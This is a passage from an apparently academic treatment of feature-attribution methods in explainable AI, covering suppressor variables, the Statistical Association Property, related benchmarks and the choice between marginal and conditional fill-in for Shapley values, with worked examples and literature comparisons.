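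## Can a model use an input that says nothing about the target?

In Correlated XOR, X1 on its own is independent of the target, yet no model can predict the target without it. A model that only adds and subtracts can also use an input that is independent of the target. Suppose one input records only noise, and the same noise contaminates a second, informative input. The first input carries no information about the target, but a model can use it to remove noise from the second. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. Researchers disagree about whether it should count in an attribution.

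### Cancelling the noise exactly

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues give two examples in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026). In the simpler one, X2 is independent of the target Y, and X1 = Y − X2. The best model, f = x1 + x2, returns Y exactly. If Y and X2 are fair coin tosses, there are four equally likely cases.

| Y | X2 | X1 = Y − X2 | f = x1 + x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
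| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Knowing X2 alone doesn't help to predict Y, which is 1 in half of the cases whether X2 is 0 or 1. But X2 is strongly relevant to Y, because it helps once we know X1. Y is 1 in one of the two rows where X1 = 0, so the probability that Y = 1 given X1 = 0 is one half. If we also know that X2 = 1, the probability is one. This happens because Y and X2 both influence X1, and two independent causes become dependent once we know their common effect.

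The model also uses X2. Going from (0, 0) to (0, 1) changes only x2 and raises the output from 0 to 1, and both points occur in the data. But the output equals Y, which is independent of X2, so a plot of the model's outputs against X2 would show no relationship. Ethnicity in the zip code example was the opposite case, a variable that the model did not use but that correlated with its output.

### Reducing noise that two inputs share

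In the second example, the noise doesn't cancel completely. The target Y is −1 or 1 with equal probability. Of the two inputs, X1 = Y + H1 and X2 = H2, only X1 depends on Y. The noise terms H1 and H2 are independent of Y and normally distributed, with mean zero, standard deviations s1 and s2, and correlation c.

The best estimate of H1 from X2 is (c·s1/s2)·X2. Subtracting this estimate from X1 leaves

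x1 − (c·s1/s2)·x2 = Y + remaining noise,

where the remaining noise has variance s1²(1 − c²) instead of s1². It is independent of X2, so X2 can't reduce it any further. The best classifier therefore predicts 1 when this difference is positive and −1 when it is negative.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, obtain the same rule from the general formula for two normally distributed classes with the same covariance matrix Σ. The best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹ times the difference between the class means. Here that difference is (2, 0), so only the first column of Σ⁻¹ matters, and it is proportional to (1, −c·s1/s2). Scaling the weights so that their squares sum to 1 gives

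w1 = 1/√(1 + (c·s1/s2)²) and w2 = −(c·s1/s2)·w1.

With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, c·s1/s2 is about 1.01. The weights are then about 0.70 for X1 and −0.71 for X2, so X2 has the slightly larger weight in absolute value, even though it contains no information about the target. This weight reduces the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.288. A classifier that uses only X1 is right 87% of the time, one that uses only X2 does no better than chance, and one that uses both is right 97% of the time.

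X2 is strongly relevant here too. If X1 = 0, both classes are equally likely. If we then learn that X2 = 0.5, the noise in X1 was probably positive, so the class is probably −1 and the probability that Y = 1 drops to 3%.

Keeping only the inputs with the largest weights would not remove suppressors. In another setting from Wilming and colleagues' paper, the noise variances are 1 and 0.15 and the correlation is −0.8. The informative input then has a weight of 0.44, and the suppressor has a weight of 0.90, about twice as large.

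### Changing the quantity and changing the number

The distinction between moving house and typing in a different zip code also applies to X2 in the first example. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) describes a model that predicts epilepsy from activity in one brain region and uses a probe in an unaffected region to remove noise. Suppose X2 is the noise at that probe, and the same noise enters X1 with the opposite sign. If the noise rises by 1, X2 rises by 1 and X1 falls by 1, so the output x1 + x2 stays the same. If someone raises only the recorded value of X2 in the file by 1, the output rises by 1.

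When Y = 1 and X2 = 0 in the table, the model receives (1, 0) and returns 1. We can raise X2 to 1 in two ways, neither of which affects Y. Raising it in the world also lowers X1 to 0, so the model receives (0, 1) and still returns 1. Raising only the number given to the model produces (1, 1), a combination that never occurs in the world, and the model returns 2.

Haufe and colleagues take the first kind of change as evidence that the model is invariant to X2, and they doubt that "using a feature" has a clear meaning in such cases. The phrase does have a clear meaning if we specify which kind of change we mean. The definition of use concerns the numbers fed to the program, so this model uses X2. Separately, changes in the real quantity X2 never affect the output, which is a fact about the model and the world together.

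In the second example, we know only that the noise terms are correlated, so the effect of a change in the world depends on its source. A disturbance that reaches both sensors shifts both inputs, but a fault in the second sensor changes only X2, just as editing the file would. Single inputs therefore sometimes change outside an analyst's experiments. With the numbers above, a second sensor stuck at 1 would lower the classifier's accuracy from 97% to 74%.

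### The Statistical Association Property

Haufe and colleagues want attributions to meet a condition they call the Statistical Association Property. A method has this property if every input Xj whose score differs from zero by more than chance would explain is statistically dependent on the target. The method may still ignore inputs that depend on the target. The definition also doesn't refer to the model, so if X1 and X2 are always equal to each other and to the target, a method that attributes the output of f = x1 to X2 has the property.

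Wilming and colleagues calculated what popular methods return for the best classifier in the second example. The gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each input, equals the weights, so it is not zero for the suppressor. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs around one case, approximately recovers the same weights. Integrated gradients, which averages slopes along a path from a reference input, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output among the inputs by working backwards through a network, also attribute importance to the suppressor. So do partial dependence plots and Shapley values, whether removed inputs are filled in independently of the remaining inputs or based on their values.

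Permutation importance shuffles one input's values among the cases and measures how much the error rises. With the numbers above, Wilming and colleagues' formulas give a rise in mean squared error of 0.51 for X2 and 1.91 for X1. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change that flips the classification. Here that change moves both inputs, X2 slightly more than X1. Pixel flipping, a common test of whether an attribution is faithful to a model, removes highly scored inputs and checks whether performance drops. Removing X2 reduces performance, so attributions that credit the suppressor score well on this test.

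A few methods gave the suppressor, X2, a score of exactly zero. The simplest is the Pattern method, which scores each input by its covariance with the model's output. The best classifier removes all the noise that can be predicted from X2, so its output is independent of X2 and the covariance is zero. M-plots and FIRM use the average output at each value of an input and return zero for the same reason.

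This result depends on the classifier being the best possible one. Consider three models of the form f = x1 − b·x2, with the same noise as before.

| Model | Accuracy | Slope in x2 | Covariance of X2 with the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = x1 | 87% | 0 | 0.51 |
| f = x1 − 0.5·x2 | 94% | −0.5 | 0.26 |
| f = x1 − 1.01·x2 | 97% | −1.01 | 0 |

The Pattern score for X2 is largest for the model that does not use X2 and zero for the model that uses it most. In the first two rows, the score also violates the Statistical Association Property, because it is non-zero although X2 is independent of the target. Haufe and colleagues write that Pattern and its successors have this property only under certain conditions, and one of them is evidently that the model is optimal. Training rarely produces exactly optimal weights, so a non-zero Pattern score may simply mean that the model left some noise in its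 output.

### Benchmarks with suppressor pixels

The first large test, in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023), used data constructed so that the suppressors were known. There were 100 datasets of 1,000 8 × 8-pixel images at each of five signal strengths. The class appeared as a pattern in the upper left and lower left corners, a distractor unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right, and correlated noise covered the whole image. A linear classifier could use the upper right corner to subtract the distractor from the upper left, which made the upper right pixels suppressors.

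The benchmark's main measure is the probability that a method ranks a random pixel that contains the class signal above a random pixel that doesn't, so chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. At the strongest signal, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate. Pattern, FIRM and two extensions of Pattern to neural networks came close to 1, while LIME and permutation importance levelled off at around 0.6. Shapley values and layer-wise relevance propagation were in between. Some methods scored the upper right corner, which contains only the distractor, higher than the lower left, which contains only the signal.

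Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) extended the test to non-linear problems in *XAI-TRIS*. They placed T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on noisy backgrounds in 64 × 64 images, and compared 16 methods on three types of model. In one version they smoothed the background noise, so that pixels outside a shape carried information about the noise inside it. Scores were mostly worse with smoothed backgrounds. On these backgrounds, a simple edge detector that ignores the model outperformed nearly all the methods when the shapes could move and rotate, or when the class depended on an XOR of their signs. In a 2026 watermark experiment that Haufe and colleagues cite, attributions also favoured visually salient features whether or not they were informative.

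Clark and colleagues attribute the fall in performance to suppressors, but their comparison changes the strength of the signal as well as the correlation in the background. They chose a different strength for most combinations of task and background to keep the classifiers accurate. For the moving shapes, the signal had a weight of 0.575 on the unsmoothed background and 0.375 on the smoothed one. The XOR task is a cleaner comparison because the weight was 0.1 on both backgrounds.

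The XOR task also exposes a problem with the Statistical Association Property. Both shapes appear in every image, each either brighter or darker than the background. The class is 0 if both are brighter or both are darker, and 1 otherwise. Each shape is bright in half of each class's images, so no single pixel's brightness depends on the class. Clark and colleagues nevertheless count the pixels of both shapes as important and say that this agrees with the earlier definition based on single inputs. By that definition, no pixel in the task would be important. Wilming and colleagues had acknowledged in the linear study that non-linear tasks might need a different definition.

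Gjølbye and colleagues combine an XOR with a suppressor. Three independent normal quantities s1, s2 and d produce the inputs x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d and x3 = d, and the target is the sign of s1·s2. The ideal model uses x3 to remove the noise from the other two inputs, recovering s1 as x1 − x3 and s2 as x2 + x3. Gradients, LIME and Shapley values all assign importance to x3. Their own method, PatternLocal, fits a linear model to the outputs near the chosen case, then scores each input by its covariance with that linear model over nearby training data. In this example, x3 scores almost zero. But x1 and x2 are also each independent of the target on their own, so assigning importance to them violates the Statistical Association Property.

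The zero for x3 also depends on using a wide neighbourhood. The derivation uses covariances from the full data, but within a very small neighbourhood the inputs vary almost independently. PatternLocal then returns roughly the gradient, which is nonzero for the suppressor.

On the XOR task from Clark and colleagues' benchmark, PatternLocal did better than every other method tested. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned the methods' settings on validation images for which they knew the correct answer, which users of real data can't do. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, LIME had one, and several of the others had none. On brain scans with artificial lesions, PatternLocal put 97% of its credit outside the lesions, and integrated gradients put 89% outside. PatternLocal did better on distance from the lesions only when the comparison was limited to the regions with the highest scores.

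All these benchmarks compare scores with the location of the class signal, without checking which pixels the model uses. If a classifier uses the upper right corner to remove the distractor, a method that correctly identifies that corner gets a lower mark.

### Should a suppressor get a score?

Haufe and colleagues base their argument on how people read attributions. In an example from Wilming and colleagues' linear study, the level of a disease marker differs between the sexes, but the disease is equally common in both. A diagnostic model is more accurate if it subtracts the baseline for each sex. A clinician who sees a high attribution score for sex may wrongly conclude that sex is linked to the disease or, knowing that it isn't, reject a good model.

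On the opposing view, an attribution describes f, so a score of zero is wrong for an input that changes f's output. Chen and colleagues' refused loan applicant needs this kind of attribution. The same view underlies the sensitivity axiom of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, who introduced integrated gradients. Under this axiom, if an input and the reference differ in one entry and their outputs differ, that entry must get a non-zero score. In the first example, (0, 1) differs from the reference (0, 0) only in x2, and the outputs are 1 and 0. The axiom therefore requires a non-zero score for X2, but the Statistical Association Property forbids one, so no method can satisfy both.

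The Dummy axiom is easier to reconcile with the Statistical Association Property, because it only requires a zero for inputs the model doesn't use. A method could satisfy both by crediting only inputs that the model uses and that depend on the target, as Wilming and colleagues suggest in the linear study. This would avoid both kinds of false credit, but unused inputs and suppressors would both get zero, so readers couldn't tell them apart.

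Leaving out suppressors is risky for debugging. In the second example, suppose a hospital installs new equipment and the noise in the two inputs is no longer correlated. The classifier still subtracts X2, which now adds noise instead of removing it, and its accuracy falls from 97% to 81%, below the 87% it would achieve with X1 alone. Engineers need to know that the model uses X2 so that they can check for this problem and avoid deleting X2 as an unneeded input. Wilming and colleagues accept that scores based on influence can help with debugging. Haufe and colleagues add that such a score doesn't show why the model uses an input. A suppressor and a hospital's watermark that happens to correlate with the diagnosis can get the same score, although they need different repairs.

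In scientific discovery, a researcher who reads scores as leads on a disease would waste time on suppressors, so checking for association with the target makes sense. But Haufe and colleagues also hope that attributions will reveal diseases that depend on interactions between several genes. If two genes affect a disease only in combination, as in an XOR, each may be independent of the disease on its own, and the Statistical Association Property would then exclude both. Replacing the property with strong relevance would include the genes, but also suppressors. Telling the two apart requires causal knowledge, since the genes influence the disease and a suppressor only influences another measurement. Even inputs with the property may be poor targets for treatment. A symptom, for example, is associated with a disease, but treating it may not cure the disease.

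Fairness audits need both kinds of information. In the first example, suppose Y = 1 means that a patient is ill and X2 = 1 that the patient is a woman, so the marker X1 = Y − X2 is one unit lower in women. The model x1 + x2 uses sex and diagnoses everyone correctly. An auditor who sees that it uses sex might demand that this input be removed. If the model then reports illness whenever the marker alone exceeds ½, it detects illness in every ill man but misses it in every ill woman.

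## Should removed inputs be filled in independently of the others or in line with them?

To find out how much a model's diagnosis depends on the patient's sex, an auditor could hide that input and see how the output changes. But a trained model needs a value for every input, so the auditor has to replace the hidden one. Auditors usually try many replacement values and average the outputs. These values can come from all patients, or only from patients who resemble this one in the remaining inputs. If the inputs correlate, the two choices lead to different scores, and the second can assign a nonzero score to an input that the model doesn't use.

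### Two ways to fill in, and the Shapley value

Let v(S) be the average output when the inputs in a set S keep their values from the case x and replacement values take the place of the rest. Marginal fill-in draws the replacements without regard to the inputs in S. If R is the set of removed inputs, this gives

v(S) = E[f(xS, XR)].

Conditional fill-in draws the replacements from their distribution given the inputs in S:

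v(S) = E[f(X) | XS = xS].

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives the example of a model whose inputs include age and possession of a driving licence. If we keep an age of 12 and remove the licence entry, marginal fill-in gives the child a licence as often as people in the data have one, whereas conditional fill-in never does. Many papers call marginal fill-in interventional and conditional fill-in observational.

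Hiding one input at a time can miss its contribution if another input can stand in for it. The Shapley value, which Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members, avoids this by starting with all inputs hidden and revealing them one by one. An input's contribution is the change in v when it enters, and its score is the average contribution over all possible orders. With n inputs, the score of input i is

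φi = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The scores add up to the difference between f(x) and the mean output. In Marques-Silva and Huang's Boolean examples every combination of values was equally likely, so the inputs were independent and both kinds of fill-in gave the same scores.

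Much of the disagreement concerns SHAP, the software package by Lundberg and Lee that made Shapley values popular in machine learning. Lundberg and Lee defined v with conditional fill-in, but because that is hard to calculate, the package approximated it with marginal fill-in. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, tried to correct the approximation. Janzing and colleagues replied that v should have been defined with marginal fill-in.

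### Two equal inputs, filled in both ways

The example with two binary inputs that are always equal shows the difference most simply. The model is f = x1, the cases (0, 0) and (1, 1) are equally likely, and we want to explain the output at (1, 1).

| Inputs that keep their values | v with conditional fill-in | v with marginal fill-in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| X1 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 | 1 | 1/2 |
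| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only where X2 keeps its value and X1 is replaced. Conditional fill-in then always replaces X1 with 1, because X1 equals X2 in the data, so the output is 1. Marginal fill-in replaces X1 with 0 or 1 equally often, so the average output is 1/2.

With two inputs there are two orders, so each score is the average of two contributions. Conditional fill-in gives

X1: ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = ¼ 
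X2: ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = ¼

and marginal fill-in gives

X1: ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − ½) = ½ 
X2: ½(½ − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.

Both pairs sum to ½, the difference between the output of 1 and the mean output. But conditional fill-in divides the credit equally between an input the model uses and one it doesn't.

With conditional fill-in, X2 raises v by ½ when it comes first, even though f does not depend on it. This does not violate the Shapley axiom that gives zero to a member who never contributes anything, because, as Janzing and colleagues explain, that axiom applies to v and not to f. The Dummy axiom from the attribution literature applies to f, and conditional fill-in violates it.

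Conditional fill-in can also give a score of 0 to an input that the model uses. For f = x1 − x2 with the same two inputs, the output is 0 in every case that can occur, so v is always 0 and both inputs score 0. Marginal fill-in gives them scores of ½ and −½ at (1, 1).

An input the model doesn't use always scores zero with marginal fill-in, and an input that is irrelevant to the output always scores zero with conditional fill-in. A score of zero doesn't establish the reverse in either case, because contributions of opposite sign can cancel.

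### Two inputs with a correlation of 0.99

Inputs needn't be exact copies for this to matter. Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, take f = x1 with two standard normal inputs whose correlation is ρ. Instead of explaining one prediction, they divide up the variance of the output, so v(S) is now the variance that the inputs in S explain. X1 alone explains all of it, X2 alone explains ρ², and together they explain all of it. The Shapley shares are therefore

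X1: 1 − ρ²/2 
X2: ρ²/2.

At ρ = 0.99, the Shapley value gives 0.51 of the total to the used input, X1, and 0.49 to the unused input, X2. The graded version of strong relevance gave them 0.0199 and 0, which are their contributions when each comes last. When each comes first, the contributions are 1 and 0.9801, and the Shapley value averages the two positions. The result is similar when the correlated input has a tiny weight instead of none. In another of Cho and Joseph's examples, f = x1 + x2 + 0.001x3, X3 has a correlation of 0.9 with X1, and X2 is independent of both. X3 gets 20% of the variance.

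In a single prediction, conditional fill-in can even give an unused input a larger score than the input the model uses. When f = x1, Rozenfeld's formula for linear models gives x1 − ρx2/2 to X1 and ρx2/2 to X2, so the unused X2 has the larger score in absolute terms whenever x1 lies between 0 and ρx2. For normal inputs, this happens with probability arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 32% at ρ = 0.85 and 45% at ρ = 0.99. Consistent with this, *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) reports a simulation with ρ = 0.85 in which conditional fill-in ranked the unused input first in more than 30% of cases. Marginal fill-in gives x1 to X1 and 0 to X2, whatever the correlation.

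### The inputs of a program as causes of its output

The main argument for marginal fill-in is causal. Suppose an illness raises both temperature and heart rate, and a model uses both to calculate a risk. Patients with a high temperature then get higher risks partly because their hearts beat faster. To isolate the effect of the temperature entry, we have to set it by hand and leave the distribution of the other entries unchanged. Janzing and colleagues show that the average output after such an intervention equals v(S) with marginal fill-in. We don't need to know how illness, temperature and heart rate influence each other, because inside the program the entries affect the output but not one another.

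Rozenfeld adds that conditional fill-in mistakes correlation for causation. With two inputs, putting X1 first gives the scores that would be appropriate if X1 caused X2, and putting X2 first gives the scores that would be appropriate if X2 caused X1. Conditional Shapley values average the two, although at most one of these causal stories can be true, and neither is true if a third variable causes both inputs. This objection is decisive if the reader takes the score as an effect of the input. It has less force if the score is meant to measure how much knowing the input would tell us about the output, since either input can be informative about the other regardless of which causes which.

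The numerical evidence for marginal fill-in from Janzing and colleagues is weaker than it appears. They used linear functions and took the true contribution of input j to be its weight times the distance of xj from its mean. On simulated normal data and smartphone motion recordings, marginal fill-in came closer to these contributions than conditional fill-in did. But for a linear function, this "true" contribution is by definition the Shapley value with marginal fill-in. The experiment therefore measures how far the two kinds of score differ, and an advocate of conditional fill-in would reject this definition of the true contribution.

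The causal argument also applies only to the program, not to the world it makes predictions about. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out that a model can predict more drownings when someone raises its entry for ice cream sales, although ice cream sales don't cause drownings. They prove that, under strong conditions, changing an input changes the model's output on average exactly when that input directly causes the target. The model must reproduce the conditional probabilities of the target exactly, the data must contain every relevant variable, no input may be a consequence of the target, and the statistical independences in the data must match the causal structure.

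### Scores that depend on impossible inputs

To calculate the marginal scores for two equal inputs, we had to evaluate the model at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. Let a be the output at (1, 0) and b the output at (0, 1), and let the model still return 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1). At (1, 1), the scores with marginal fill-in are

X1: (1 + a − b)/4 
X2: (1 − a + b)/4.

So the division of credit depends entirely on the model's outputs in the two impossible cases. The function f = x1 has a = 1 and b = 0, which gives scores of ½ and 0. If a model returned 9 at (1, 0) and 0 at (0, 1), the scores would be 2.5 and −2, even though its output on real data never exceeds 1. Training does not push a neural network toward sensible outputs at such points. With conditional fill-in, the scores would still be ¼ and ¼.

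Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) give a more ordinary example in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Analysts often add the product of two measurements as a third input, X3 = X1·X2. If marginal fill-in then replaces X3 but keeps X1 and X2, the three values will almost always violate the equation.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, measured how often the problem makes an explanation wrong. They generated 10,000 cases with 20 inputs each. In 99% of the cases, all the inputs were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. The other 1% were outliers, in which the first five inputs were readings of the opposite value. A tree-based detector separated the outliers perfectly, and they counted an explanation as correct if the first five inputs got the five largest scores.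 Marginal fill-in failed for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Conditional fill-in made far fewer errors. Marginal fill-in mixes readings of 0 with readings of 1, so it creates outliers even from ordinary values. The scores are then based on comparing a real outlier with artificial ones.

This is good evidence that marginal fill-in can obscure why a case is unusual. It is weaker evidence about which inputs the detector uses, because "correct" here means identifying the inputs that break the pattern in the data. The detector can recognise a break only by comparing those five inputs with the other fifteen. Frye and colleagues also knew the exact conditional distributions because they generated the data, whereas analysts normally have to estimate them.

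Evaluating a model on impossible inputs also makes deliberate deception possible. Taufiq and colleagues describe an attack by Slack and colleagues, who built a classifier that decides by race alone when its input looks realistic and by unrelated columns when it doesn't. Marginal fill-in mostly evaluates the classifier on unrealistic inputs, so race can get almost no credit even though it decides every real case. Strictly speaking, the classifier uses both race and the unrelated columns, but a score is useless to an auditor if it gives almost no credit to the only input that matters in practice.

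### Information that reaches the output through other inputs

Aas and colleagues derive conditional fill-in from the meaning of v(S). If v(S) is meant to be our best estimate of f(x) when we know only the inputs in S, it should use all the information those inputs give about the rest. The conditional average is the estimate with the smallest squared error. They argue that, by this standard, marginal fill-in can give very wrong explanations even for a linear model. Their argument is sound if removing an input means not knowing its value. Janzing and colleagues instead take removal to mean that someone has set the input's value independently of the others.

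A different argument is based on proxies. According to Kumar and colleagues, Adler and colleagues (2018) hold that an input indirectly influences a model if the remaining inputs carry its information. In König and colleagues' example, ethnicity influenced the model indirectly through zip code. Adler and colleagues measured how the model's accuracy depends on such indirect information. Conditional fill-in follows the same principle, since it gives an input credit for helping predict inputs that the model uses.

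Frye and colleagues tested this on census data. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network's predictions matched the old one's for 98.5% of people. The score for sex fell to zero with marginal fill-in but stayed about the same with conditional fill-in. Zero is the correct score for a network that no longer uses the entry for sex, but it doesn't show whether the outputs still differ by sex. Frye and colleagues see it as a failure because the new network treats men and women almost exactly as the old one did.

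Frye and colleagues also show that conditional scores depend only on the data when the model is the best possible predictor. In that case, f(x) is the true probability of the target given all inputs, v(S) is the true probability given the inputs in S, and an input that is irrelevant to the target gets a score of zero. To check this, they trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict whether people had taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of those inputs. The average gain in accuracy from adding an input closely matched its conditional score in the original forest.

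This close tie to the data is also a weakness when the aim is to describe a model, because adding a column that the model ignores can change the scores. Kumar and colleagues prove this in general, and a small example shows it. Let A and B be independent fair coin tosses, and let f be 1 only when both are 1. At (1, 1), each gets a score of 3/8. If we add a column C that always equals B, conditional fill-in gives 5/12 to A and 1/6 each to B and C. The model is the same, but A now appears to matter two and a half times as much as B. Marginal fill-in leaves A and B at 3/8 and gives C zero.

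### The credit-risk and gene-expression experiments

Chen and colleagues ran one experiment for each of the two purposes they distinguish. For the refused loan applicant, who needs scores that are "true to the model", they trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans to predict default. They ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value, once with each kind of fill-in. Then they replaced up to ten of the highest-ranked inputs, one after another, with their average values. The predicted log odds of default fell much further when the ranking came from marginal fill-in.

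The result follows from the algebra of the model. In a logistic regression, the log odds are a weighted sum of the inputs, so replacing an input with its mean lowers the log odds by exactly that input's marginal score, and no other ranking could have done better. The experiment does show that an applicant who followed conditional scores would waste changes on entries that the model doesn't use. But it changes only the numbers in the form, not the applicant's actual circumstances.

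For the biologist, who needs scores that are "true to the data", Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They then fitted a Lasso model, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many weights to zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their scores. Conditional fill-in recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal fill-in at each position in the ranking, and both did better than a random order. When two genes correlate, a Lasso often keeps one and drops the other, and conditional fill-in gives the dropped gene some credit.

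Changing the model achieved much the same result without conditional fill-in. An elastic net adds a second penalty, on the squares of the weights, which tends to spread weight over correlated genes. Marginal scores for an elastic net recovered more of the true genes than marginal scores for the Lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the quantities for conditional fill-in took six hours on a laptop. Chen and colleagues report both experiments as curves rather than as single effect sizes, and the gene experiment used an invented response that was a linear sum. The gene experiment still shows that an analyst who wants correlated inputs to receive credit can change the model instead of the attribution method.

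### The same choice in permutation importance

The same issue arises in permutation importance when only one input is removed, because shuffling an input's values among the cases is a form of marginal fill-in. The conditional version instead draws each replacement from the input's distribution given the other inputs in that case.

The model is again f = x1, with two standard normal inputs that have correlation r, and the error is the mean squared change in the output. Whatever r is, shuffling X1 gives an error of 2, because it replaces X1 with an independent value of the same variance, and shuffling X2 gives an error of zero. The conditional version replaces X1 with a new draw from its distribution given X2, which has variance 1 − r². The old and new values are independent given X2, so the error for X1 is 2(1 − r²), or about 0.04 at r = 0.99. The error for X2 is still zero.

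The conditional version is thus twice E[Var(f(X) | Si)], the graded measure of strong relevance. It gives unused inputs no credit, because all the other inputs, including the ones the model uses, keep their values. Conditional Shapley values give unused inputs credit only because they also average over sets from which the used input is missing. However, the conditional version gives almost no credit to a used input that has a close substitute.

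Marginal permutation importance avoids this but, like marginal Shapley values, tests the model on unrealistic inputs. At r = 0.99, shuffling raises the standard deviation of the difference between X1 and X2 from 0.14 to 1.41. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Hooker and Mentch showing that the resulting scores can depend heavily on how a model extrapolates to such inputs.

### Restricting marginal fill-in to plausible inputs

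Several proposals try to combine the advantages of both approaches. ManifoldShap, from Taufiq and colleagues, fills in removed inputs independently of the remaining ones but discards combinations that fall outside a region of plausible inputs, such as all points above some minimum probability density. This requires only a classifier that recognises plausible inputs, rather than a conditional distribution for every set of inputs.

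In the simulation with f = x1 and a correlation of 0.85, Taufiq and colleagues chose a region that contained 99.9% of the data. ManifoldShap ranked the unused input, X2, first in 4% of cases, compared with none for marginal fill-in and more than 30% for conditional fill-in. They then added 5·x2 to the model outside the region. After this change, marginal fill-in ranked X2 first in over half of the cases, compared with about 10% for ManifoldShap.

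They also repeated the attack by Slack and colleagues on records of 6,172 defendants in Florida and on American crime statistics, but made the test harder by using unrelated columns that correlated with race. Both marginal and conditional fill-in gave the top score to an unrelated column more often than to race. ManifoldShap put race first in most cases and an unrelated column first in none.

With ManifoldShap, unused inputs are no longer guaranteed to score zero. For two inputs that are always equal, the plausible region contains only (0, 0) and (1, 1). If we keep X2 = 1, the restriction discards (0, 1) and leaves only (1, 1), so v is 1, just as with conditional fill-in, and each input gets ¼. A larger region brings the scores closer to the marginal ones but includes more inputs on which the model's behaviour is arbitrary. ManifoldShap helps most when inputs are moderately correlated and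 doesn't help when they are copies of each other.

### Splitting the credit, or weighting the orders

Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, keep conditional fill-in but divide each contribution into two parts. Their example is a risk model, f = x1, used in two settings. In court, X1 is a record of reoffending and X2 is race, and the convict should learn that the model doesn't use race. In a hospital, X1 is a high heart rate and X2 is obesity, and the patient might want to know that losing weight could lower their heart rate and therefore their predicted risk.

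The direct part is the change in the output from setting input i by hand while the removed inputs keep the distribution they had before i entered. The indirect part is the further change once the removed inputs adjust to the value of i. For the two equal inputs at (1, 1), X1's ¼ is all direct and X2's ¼ is all indirect. The direct part of an unused input is always zero. The split also shows use that conditional fill-in misses, as in f = x1 − x2, where X1 gets a direct ¼ and an indirect −¼.

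However, the direct parts don't sum to the difference between the output and its mean, and calculating them requires both conditional distributions and impossible inputs. The interpretation of the hospital example also assumes that obesity causes a high heart rate, which correlation alone can't establish. If a high heart rate caused obesity instead, X2 would get the same indirect credit, but losing weight would not lower the risk.

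Proportional marginal effects, a measure by Herin and colleagues that Cho and Joseph build on, instead give the orders unequal weights when dividing up the output's variance. For f = x1, the unused input gets exactly zero at any correlation below 1. In the example with the weight of 0.001, the share of X3 drops from 20% to 0.00005%. The measure describes the model as a whole, not single predictions. It also can't show which of two exact copies the model uses, because it depends only on the joint distribution of inputs and output, which is the same in either case.

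### Fill-in that follows causes in the world

Causal Shapley values, which Taufiq and colleagues attribute to Heskes and colleagues (2020), replace removed inputs with the values they would take if someone changed the remaining quantities in the world. The hospital patient wants to know the effects of such changes. Suppose the model uses X1 but not X2. If X2 causes X1, raising X2 also raises X1, so X2 gets credit for its effect through X1. If X2 is instead a consequence of X1, raising it doesn't change X1, and it gets no credit.

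Asymmetric Shapley values, a related method by Frye, Rowat and Feige, also use conditional fill-in but average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. Here are the scores that all these methods except proportional marginal effects give for f = x1 at (1, 1) when the two inputs are always equal.

| Method | X1 (used) | X2 (not used) |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal fill-in | ½ | 0 |
| Conditional fill-in | ¼ | ¼ |
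| ManifoldShap | ¼ | ¼ |
| Conditional, direct part | ¼ | 0 |
| Conditional, indirect part | 0 | ¼ |
| Causal, if X1 causes X2 | ½ | 0 |
| Causal, if X2 causes X1 | ¼ | ¼ |
| Asymmetric, if X1 causes X2 | ½ | 0 |
| Asymmetric, if X2 causes X1 | 0 | ½ |

In the last row, the unused input gets all the credit because it is the original cause. That may be the right answer for someone who wants to intervene in the world, but it would be a badly misleading description of the program.

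Both causal methods require knowledge of what causes what, which analysts often lack. Asymmetric Shapley values can work with partial knowledge, but Kumar and colleagues consider their sensitivity to causal assumptions a serious limitation. Rozenfeld replies that leaving out causal assumptions only replaces explicit ones with implicit ones. That is a fair point about effects in the world, but when deciding whether a program uses an input, we already know the causal structure, because the inputs determine the output. Marginal fill-in gives an unused input a score of zero without further assumptions, although the scores it gives to used inputs may still depend on cases that never happen.

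## How well can the conditional distributions be estimated?

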